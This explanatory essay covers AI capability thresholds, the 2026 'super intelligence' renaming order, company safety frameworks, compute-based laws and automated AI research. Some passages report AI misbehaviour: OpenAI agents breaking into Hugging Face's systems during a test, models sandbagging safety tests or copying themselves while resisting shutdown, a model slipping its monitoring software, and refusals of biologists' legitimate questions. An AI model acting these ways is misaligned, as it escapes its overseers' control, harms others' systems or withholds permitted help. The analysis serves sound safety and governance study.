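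Chalmers expects most contested philosophical words to have several useful concepts near them, each suited to a different role. He would have people say what they want the concept for and then find out what serves that purpose, instead of asking what something really is. A measure of paid work may be best for predicting unemployment, and a measure of learning may be best for predicting how a system will cope with a new job. This approach is much like Toner's advice to name the particular milestone. Chalmers allows that one concept might be more useful than all its rivals. If that were true of general intelligence, it would be a good idea to keep the word for that concept, but so far nobody has shown that it is.

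### Executive Order 14434

In September 2026, the US government adopted a new term for AI without changing what the term covers. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that the United States should say "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. He signed Executive Order 14434 on September 29, according to the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

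Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the text of Trump's order. Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Agencies do not have to alter existing regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents, and the order does not change the wording of statutes. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that the order imposes no duties on private companies and has no penalties.

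For now, the order defines "super intelligence" as whatever federal law already defined as artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives the main part of that definition, which covers any machine-based system that pursues goals set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. This probably includes a spam filter. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean something far more demanding. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

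The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new legal definition reflecting the technology's "transformative" abilities, along with any changes to existing statutes. No definition seems to have been made public by the end of that month. The adviser may have delivered one privately, since the order only requires him to send it to the president. As Arnold & Porter point out, only Congress can change the statutory definition. If it did, the change would affect more than wording, because some products might newly fall under existing AI laws and others might escape them.

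California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an opposing order the day after Trump's so that state agencies would continue to say "artificial intelligence", according to the Argentine news site Infobae.

Federal agencies have begun to comply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that it was updating its language. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the president used the new name for a group that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary. On October 8 he wrote on social media that the White House considers anyone who says "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY".

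He then claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), dates this post to Saturday, November 28, the day the proposed definition was due. Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately gave details. According to the Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), the SEC could issue guidance or question companies that use the old term in their filings. A binding rule would probably require a formal process, including an estimate of the costs to companies. Opponents could also sue, arguing that the First Amendment forbids the government to compel speech.

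### What the new name does

Chalmers's test is easy to apply to the renaming. Without either term, the order says that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the field got its name, and that they help people do things that were previously impossible. Many enthusiasts believe both claims and still say "AI", while someone who doubts both may say "SI" because of the order. Agreement about the technology would therefore not bring agreement about the name. Since the legal definition has not changed, using "super intelligence" in a federal report adds no information about which systems the report refers to.

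The main purpose of the new name seems to be persuasion. Hindustan Times describes it as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. A new name may help if people dislike the old one, but they mostly object to things like electricity prices and job losses, which a new name doesn't change. It could also backfire with anyone who has heard superintelligence described as a danger to humanity. Pollsters could test the effect by asking two groups the same questions, using the old name for one and the new name for the other.

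The name also lets people show loyalty. The Straits Times reports that Elon Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event. His listeners learned that he was willing to use the president's word, but nothing about the technology. Companies that do business with the government have a more practical reason to care about the name. Arnold & Porter advise them to consider their wording carefully in proposals and filings, because the executive branch has said that it will not acknowledge the old terms. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares the order to the president's earlier renamings of a gulf and a lake.

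The confusion may hurt researchers and legislators most, because they already used "superintelligence" for something that does not exist yet. Infobae reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence. He presumably means machines that surpass everyone, but a reader who knows only the order's definition might think the ban would cover spam filters. A well-drafted bill would avoid this problem by defining its terms, but it will be harder to avoid in speeches, headlines and surveys, where people rarely give definitions.

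## Thresholds for catastrophic capability

The companies that build the most advanced AI base their safety policies on particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-protected computers, rather than on whether a model is AGI. In these policies, a capability threshold is a stated ability that triggers specified safeguards or decisions once a system has it, or may have it.

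The argument for capability thresholds is that a system's danger does not depend on how general it is. A program that could design a pandemic virus and do nothing else would not be AGI under most definitions, but its owners would need to guard it as carefully as a general system with the same ability. A machine as versatile as an average adult, but no better at anything, might count as AGI without being able to do anything people can't already do, though its owners could run many copies. People who disagree about what "AGI" means can also agree that a model that helps amateurs make weapons needs safeguards.

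### From a described harm to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of threshold, High and Critical. The High threshold for biology and chemistry is a good example of how a threshold works:

1. OpenAI describes a harm. It covers only "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Here, the harm is more frequent terrorist attacks with known kinds of biological or chemical weapon.
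2. It identifies an ability that would enable the harm. The model would have to give meaningful help in creating such weapons to "novices", people with only a basic technical background. Help counts only if it goes beyond what novices could have managed with the tools of 2021.
3. It tests for the ability. Automated tests come first, each with a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by outside experts, can follow.
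4. People make a judgement. A group of OpenAI's leaders weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's top management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.
5. The judgement triggers safeguards. OpenAI must protect the model against theft, and before releasing it must have strong measures against misuse, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring its users.

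The tests are all indirect, since nobody can ask volunteers to make a weapon. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available tools, because a determined criminal might get around the refusals. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people often find ways to get more out of a model after its release. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

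A High ability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, while a Critical ability could open an unprecedented one. Critical models need safeguards during development as well as before release, because a model may be dangerous inside the company building it. In biology, a model would be Critical if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

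### Three companies' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for AI systems in sensitive positions that could sabotage people's work, and one is for automated research. For each, Anthropic separately lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks. In April 2026 the company also introduced "tracked" capability levels in some areas, according to a later addition to its announcement of the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025).

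| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2025 | July 2026 | April 2026 |
| Harm it has in mind | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | The most severe harms, "such as existential threats" or the destabilisation of global systems | "Severe risks" |
| Threshold for biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold for cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes |
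| Threshold for AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does any level require the ability to cause extinction? | No | No | Apparently not |

Anthropic comes closest to mentioning extinction, in a footnote that uses the phrase "existential threats" to explain what it means by catastrophic risk. The phrase describes the kind of danger the policy is meant to address, and no threshold requires a model to pose an existential threat. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, and OpenAI mentions millions of deaths in connection with its Critical level for biology. OpenAI's general definition of severe harm starts much lower and would include an attack that killed 8,000 people, about one in every million alive.

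Setting thresholds so far below extinction makes sense because nobody could safely test whether a model can kill everyone, and a company that waited for proof might not get the chance to respond. The thresholds are also useful to people who think extinction by AI is nearly impossible, because most of them still want to prevent an attack that kills thousands.

### GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. Less than four weeks later, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did have them. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical in any area.

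A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected and important systems and write working attacks on them, without human help. (These attacks are called "zero-day exploits" because the software's makers have had no time to fix the flaw.) The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

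OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, in which a model has to write attacks for known security flaws. Astra scored 100%, but its training data might have included information about those flaws. OpenAI therefore collected 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

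This is strong evidence that Astra is dangerous, but it does not match OpenAI's first condition word for word:

| What the condition requires | What OpenAI published about Astra |
|---|---|
| Attacks on previously unknown flaws | Several, including two in V8 |
| "Many" well-protected, important systems | Detailed results for browser software and one operating system |
| No human intervention | OpenAI's conclusion that nobody has to guide each step |

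OpenAI may have more evidence than it published. If not, it read the word "many" cautiously, which is the right way to err when the possible harm is so large. In November it also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model made for security work, Critical. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI reported that this model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

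Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced security abilities, and added monitoring that can stop the model in the middle of a task. It also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for Sol. If an attacker made ten such attempts and each independently had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and other safeguards might catch the attacker, but a refusal rate above 90% is not enough by itself.

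OpenAI did not follow its framework in every respect. In 2025 it said it would halt development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days after the first warning about Astra, still described the update as a plan. The company had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back its largest training run until August 28. By September it had described its safeguards for Astra and judged them sufficient, but it does not seem to have published a general Critical standard that outsiders could use to check that judgement.

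### Claude and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known kinds of weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 is for new weapons, which are much harder to make. Anthropic thinks the main obstacle to making them is a shortage of experts, since perhaps a few hundred people in the world have the necessary knowledge. A model reaches CB-2 if a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs could use it in place of one of those experts.

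Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2 in the model's system card, which describes how it was tested. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same rating in September 2026. It also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, as CB-1 and released it with the same protections as Opus 5. These include programs that check conversations for dangerous content, special access for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards.

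The word "treated" makes the CB-1 rating easier to defend, because Anthropic can apply the protections without proving that a novice could make a weapon with Claude's help. If Anthropic is wrong, the main harm is that Claude refuses to answer biologists' legitimate questions.

A mistake about CB-2 could be much worse. Whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist is also hard to tell, because very few people are qualified to judge and a model can help an expert without being able to replace one. A model that made a specialist three times as productive but was useless to a team without one would make new weapons more likely, yet on a literal reading it would not reach CB-2.

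Outsiders have begun to check these judgements. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's conclusion that another of its models had not reached CB-2. The review points out that this conclusion depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human labour. The most recent automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of, which involved designing RNA sequences, dated from May 2026. Tests with human experts are probably more realistic, but they are slow and hard for others to repeat.

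### A trial with novices in the laboratory

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues directly tested whether AI helps novices in the laboratory. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models or only the internet for a series of tasks in handling and building viruses. In the group with language models, 5.2% finished the series, compared with 6.6% of the other group.

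The trial was too small to show that the models were useless. The percentages correspond to about four successes with the models and five without, so one more success with the models would have removed nearly all of the difference. A trial needs roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. This one had fewer than 80 in each, so the models could have doubled a novice's chances without the trial detecting it. The group with language models also did better on most of the individual tasks, though these differences could have been due to chance.

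The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, because Hong and colleagues would have noticed if the models had enabled half of the novices to finish. It also shows how far a good score on written biology questions can be from success in the lab, where people have to keep cells alive and notice when something has gone wrong.

The participants used models from mid-2025, which were more than six months old when the results appeared. Companies have since released several stronger generations, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to exist. A company that releases a model every couple of months cannot run a large laboratory trial on each one before deciding on safeguards, so it has to rely on quicker, less realistic tests or apply the safeguards without knowing whether they are necessary.

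### What the law covers

Legislators face a similar problem when they decide which AI systems a law should cover. The main laws on advanced AI define their scope by the amount of computation used to train a model, and they don't use the word "AGI". Computation is easy to count, and a developer can estimate it before training starts.

The European Union's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which show significant generality and can competently do a wide range of tasks. This definition is close to some weak definitions of AGI, but ordinary language models already meet it. Stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations,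 and the European Commission can designate other models as having systemic risk.

California's SB 53 sets the limit ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has followed California's definitions closely since legislators amended it in 2026.

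A model whose training took 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the European presumption but not under California's law. A small model trained only on biological data could fall below both limits, even if it were more dangerous than a large chatbot. Legislators accept such errors because a count of operations gives a clear result, whereas a company could argue for years about whether its model was AGI.

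The legal definitions of harm differ from the companies' own. An attack that killed 60 people would count as catastrophic under California law but would fall well below the "thousands" in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI (2026) therefore publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the laws, and Anthropic also addresses the legal definitions in separate documents.

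SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law specifies which developers need a policy and what kind of harm it must address, but developers choose their own thresholds for which abilities would be too dangerous.

### Companies that set their own limits

Critics object that a company can move a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. The main example is Anthropic's rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The May 2025 version let Anthropic deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the required safeguards were in place. The new version commits Anthropic to its own plans but no longer to everything it thinks is necessary for safety, because some of that depends on what other companies do.

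Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

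In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The commenter argued that if Anthropic had always meant to keep its promise only while others made similar ones, it could have said so at the start. The complaint is fair even if the new reasoning is sound, because people may have trusted Anthropic, or gone to work there, on the basis of a promise that turned out to have an unstated condition.

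The policy has also changed quickly in smaller ways. Anthropic's revision log and latest version (2026) show five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Anthropic says one of them revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to fit the danger better. The company's models were getting close enough to that threshold for the exact wording to matter.

The other companies have similar freedom. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more careful than the other developer. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not specify how sure it has to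 be that its safeguards work. An analysis of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

These serious weaknesses lie in who makes and enforces the promises, and they would be worse if the promises referred to AGI. Anyone can compare two dated versions of Anthropic's policy and see what the company gave up, whereas a company that had promised to stop at AGI could avoid stopping by redefining the term. Some revisions are also improvements, since nobody has much experience with these tests. The obvious remedy is for someone other than the developer to set the thresholds or check the results. Anthropic itself thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which developers have to show that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough.

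### "Cannot rule out"

Thresholds may seem to replace one vague term with another. OpenAI first announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in Astra, and one can rarely rule anything out completely. The thresholds also contain words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "many".

The phrase doesn't specify how much doubt is enough, but it refers to a stated ability, so better evidence can settle whether a model has it. For Astra, this took 25 days, after which OpenAI concluded from further tests that the model was Critical. By contrast, the people who argued in September about whether Astra was AGI had plenty of test results, but many still disagreed because they meant different things by "AGI".

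Acting on doubt leads to false alarms. Suppose that 1 in 20 new models has a dangerous ability, and that a company's tests raise doubts about every dangerous model and about 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 200 models, the tests would flag all 10 dangerous ones and 19 of the 190 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the flagged models would be harmless. That may be acceptable if the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they prevent. It is harder to accept if the response is to halt development, so a company has a reason to demand more certainty when the danger is greatest.

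Doubt about whether a system is dangerous also depends on how thoroughly the company tests it. A company that runs only easy tests may truthfully report that it has no evidence of danger. A threshold therefore needs a rule for how thorough the tests must be, and outsiders should be able to check that the company followed it.

### Dangers that nobody listed

A threshold can only protect people from a danger that somebody has thought of. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring dangers to be measurable is practical, since a threshold is not much use without a test, but it leaves out any danger that nobody knows how to measure, however severe. The last criterion leaves out harms that build up slowly, if people could still remedy them.

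The companies also disagree about which capabilities need thresholds. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation later that year. Astra's most alarming ability, carrying out cyberattacks, would not have crossed any of Anthropic's four thresholds, because none of them covers it.

Companies can add dangers to their lists as they learn about them, and OpenAI keeps a second list of abilities that it studies but does not yet track as closely. These include a model's ability to help people make or obtain nuclear or radiological weapons, to deliberately do badly on safety tests, and to survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown. Such lists help only with dangers that people already suspect. A measure of general ability may work better for complete surprises, because a model that is much more capable overall is more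 likely to have unexpected abilities.

OpenAI has proposed something of this kind. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, it suggested that companies base shared thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then:

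perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives the four words of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. A model choosing between four equally likely words each time would have the same perplexity. A better model has a lower perplexity.

OpenAI calls this measure its "closest approximation of model IQ". To go beyond the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. The proposal avoids the need to list every danger in advance, and a number is harder to dispute than a claim to have built AGI. But companies would have to agree on which text to use and how to divide it into units, since both affect the result. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not which dangers it poses. Two models could score equally well when only one of them might be able to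 explain how to make a weapon. A perplexity threshold would be a reasonable addition to thresholds for particular abilities but a poor substitute for them.

### Separate abilities and the power to end humanity

These thresholds may seem irrelevant to someone who cares mainly about extinction. A model that can break into computers cannot necessarily kill everyone. Even one that was Critical in both cybersecurity and biology might be unable to plan a long campaign, deal with resistance or keep its own hardware running. So a company could cross every threshold on its list without building anything that meets niplav's criterion, which requires software to be able to cause human extinction even if people try to prevent it.

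Thresholds for catastrophic capability are meant to give warning before a system becomes powerful enough to end humanity, so they work as intended if a system crosses them while most of the harm can still be prevented. They may give no warning if abilities improve suddenly between one test and the next, or if the danger comes from an ability the thresholds don't cover.

Abilities can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one case OpenAI recognises, a model with High cyber abilities that could also act for a long time without direction might get past the software that confines and monitors it. OpenAI could then be unable to track all the other dangers, including those for which the model had seemed safe. This kind of autonomy is on OpenAI's second list, of abilities it still only studies. If a model has it and is also High or Critical in a tracked area, one response OpenAI proposes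 is to require a report on safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions.

Most thresholds still concern one ability at a time, and a model might be just below several of them. Separate tests would not show what the model could do by combining its abilities. Longer tests, in which a model pursues a goal by any means available in a simulated environment, could reveal more. They would also come closer to measuring the ability that niplav's criterion concerns, which is to succeed when people are trying to stop the model.

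## Automated AI research as a threshold

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include a threshold for automated AI research, even though such research does not directly hurt anyone. The concern is that if AI did most of a company's research, its models might gain dangerous abilities within weeks, before anyone had prepared safeguards. People who worry about this think the event to watch for is AI taking over its own development, regardless of its other abilities.

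I. J. Good's 1965 version of this argument relied on a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. The current version requires only that AI be good at designing AI. Toner would rather people name milestones such as fully automated AI research than talk about AGI. Sarma and colleagues consider AI speeding up AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in ability. They recommend that, if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, governments revise any plans that assume slow progress.

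Some people building such systems share the concern. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the dangers of faster progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. One of OpenAI's reasons for continuing is that an automated researcher could also work on safety. At Anthropic, though, safety received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research in one week of July 2026, and about 12% of the computing power used for research carried out by AI, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it classified as capability work anything that helped safety and capabilities equally.

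### What counts as automated research

"Recursive self-improvement", the usual name for this process, suggests a single program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the improvements can come from many AI agents, people, automated tests and computers working together. The process is recursive if each round of improvements makes the next round easier. AI can therefore help with research for years without starting such a process.

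TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* reports that Sam Altman announced two targets for OpenAI in October 2025: an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached the first target. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher is supposed to advance both AI and AI safety under human supervision, but OpenAI does not specify how much supervision it could need and still count as automated.

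The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term "automated coder" for an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. People would still decide what to try and how to interpret the results.

Anthropic measures both speed and the division of labour. Its threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. For example, if its models used to gain 10 points a year on some index of ability, they would have to gain 20 a year and keep doing so. The company also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which it introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the Epoch AI scale on which the index is based. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", doing most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person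 supervises. At level 5, it finds a problem, decides what to do, and builds, tests and installs the solution without anyone's help.

| Threshold or measure | What it concerns | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern (OpenAI) | Ability to do well-defined tasks | Choose and direct the tasks |
| Automated researcher (OpenAI) | Ability to advance AI and AI safety | Supervise |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | Ability to do all the programming | Choose the experiments and interpret the results |
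| Work that Claude "leads" (Anthropic) | Share of research tasks | Give the instruction and supervise |
| Twofold acceleration (Anthropic) | Speed of progress | Anything |

The share of research tasks that AI leads and the speed of a company's progress don't always rise together. AI could lead 90% of the tasks without speeding up progress much if the other 10% took up most of the time. A company could also double its speed by buying more chips, with little help from AI.

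### A simple model of the feedback

Suppose AI does all the research. Let A be the level of the AI software, measured by how much research it does per month on a fixed set of computers, and let I be all the research effort so far. A simple model has two equations:

A = I^r

dI/dt = A

In the first equation, software improves as effort accumulates. If total effort doubles, the software becomes 2.3 times as good when r is 1.2 and 1.7 times as good when r is 0.8. In the second equation, effort accumulates twice as fast when the software is twice as good.

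It follows how long each doubling of A takes:

1. For A to double, I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), because (2^(1/r))^r = 2.
2. Each doubling therefore starts from a total that is 2^(1/r) times as large, and needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last.
3. The software does this effort twice as fast as it did at the same stage of the last doubling.
4. Time is effort divided by speed, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last.

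This ratio is about 0.89 for r = 1.2 and about 1.19 for r = 0.8. The small difference adds up. If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives:

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 14.3 months | 12 months | 10.7 months |
| Fifth doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 7.6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 57 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| All ten doublings | 24.6 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |

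With r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years. No real software could improve without limit, so the model must become inaccurate before then. With r = 0.8, progress slows even though AI does all the research and keeps getting better at it. I. J. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) replies that it might not, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines improve.

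The model leaves out several things that could slow progress. One is the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. Twice as many ideas are not twice as useful without more chips to test them on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

People can also be a bottleneck. If programming took up half the time in AI research, an automated coder that worked instantly would make research at most twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. The Decoder reported that human review of code had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026.

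*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay to its model, because a company has to train, test and deploy an improved AI before that AI can help with research. The value of r may also fall. For instance, if a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency.

Other omitted factors would make progress faster. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, so a company's progress might speed up even with r below 1.

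### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI progress has a "self-sustaining acceleration", which would mean that it was speeding up even without any growth in staff or chips. By their reckoning, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- The return to research is how much faster algorithms improve for a given increase in the growth of research effort. It corresponds to r in the simple model. They put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
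- The effect of algorithms on ability is about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.
- The effect of ability on research is how much research effort increases for each extra point on that index. Nobody has measured it well.

The last number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

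For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, that Claude made them four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15% a point, the engineers would have been more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration.

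Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains, so even 9% may be too high as an average. But the effect has probably grown, and for the newest models it could be much larger than the average since early 2025. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Forecasts also vary. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective computing power (which takes better algorithms into account) would become three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Clark's target sounds harder to reach, so the gap probably reflects different views about AI more than different definitions.

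### What the companies measured in 2026

Most of the available figures are self-reported. Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (or 1% in March, according to The Business Times). At least 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its records and internal messages for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude assigned the levels.

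A company that uses its own model to judge how much work the model does may get an answer biased in either direction. The large rise since February is more convincing than the exact figure of 26%, if Anthropic rated both months the same way. The index also counts kinds of task, so it does not show how much each matters to progress. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures.

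OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of work by an AI agent. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day. These figures measure how much OpenAI uses agents, but not whether the agents' work is useful. The company's data on success are more informative. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI doubts that overall progress is keeping pace with these measurements.

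In September, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had not seen a sustained twofold acceleration. Newer figures are closer to that threshold. The system card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. On November 5, METR published the first detailed outside estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. After about 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR concluded that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Its estimate was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

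METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but is very unsure of that number. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that it rarely makes important contributions on its own.

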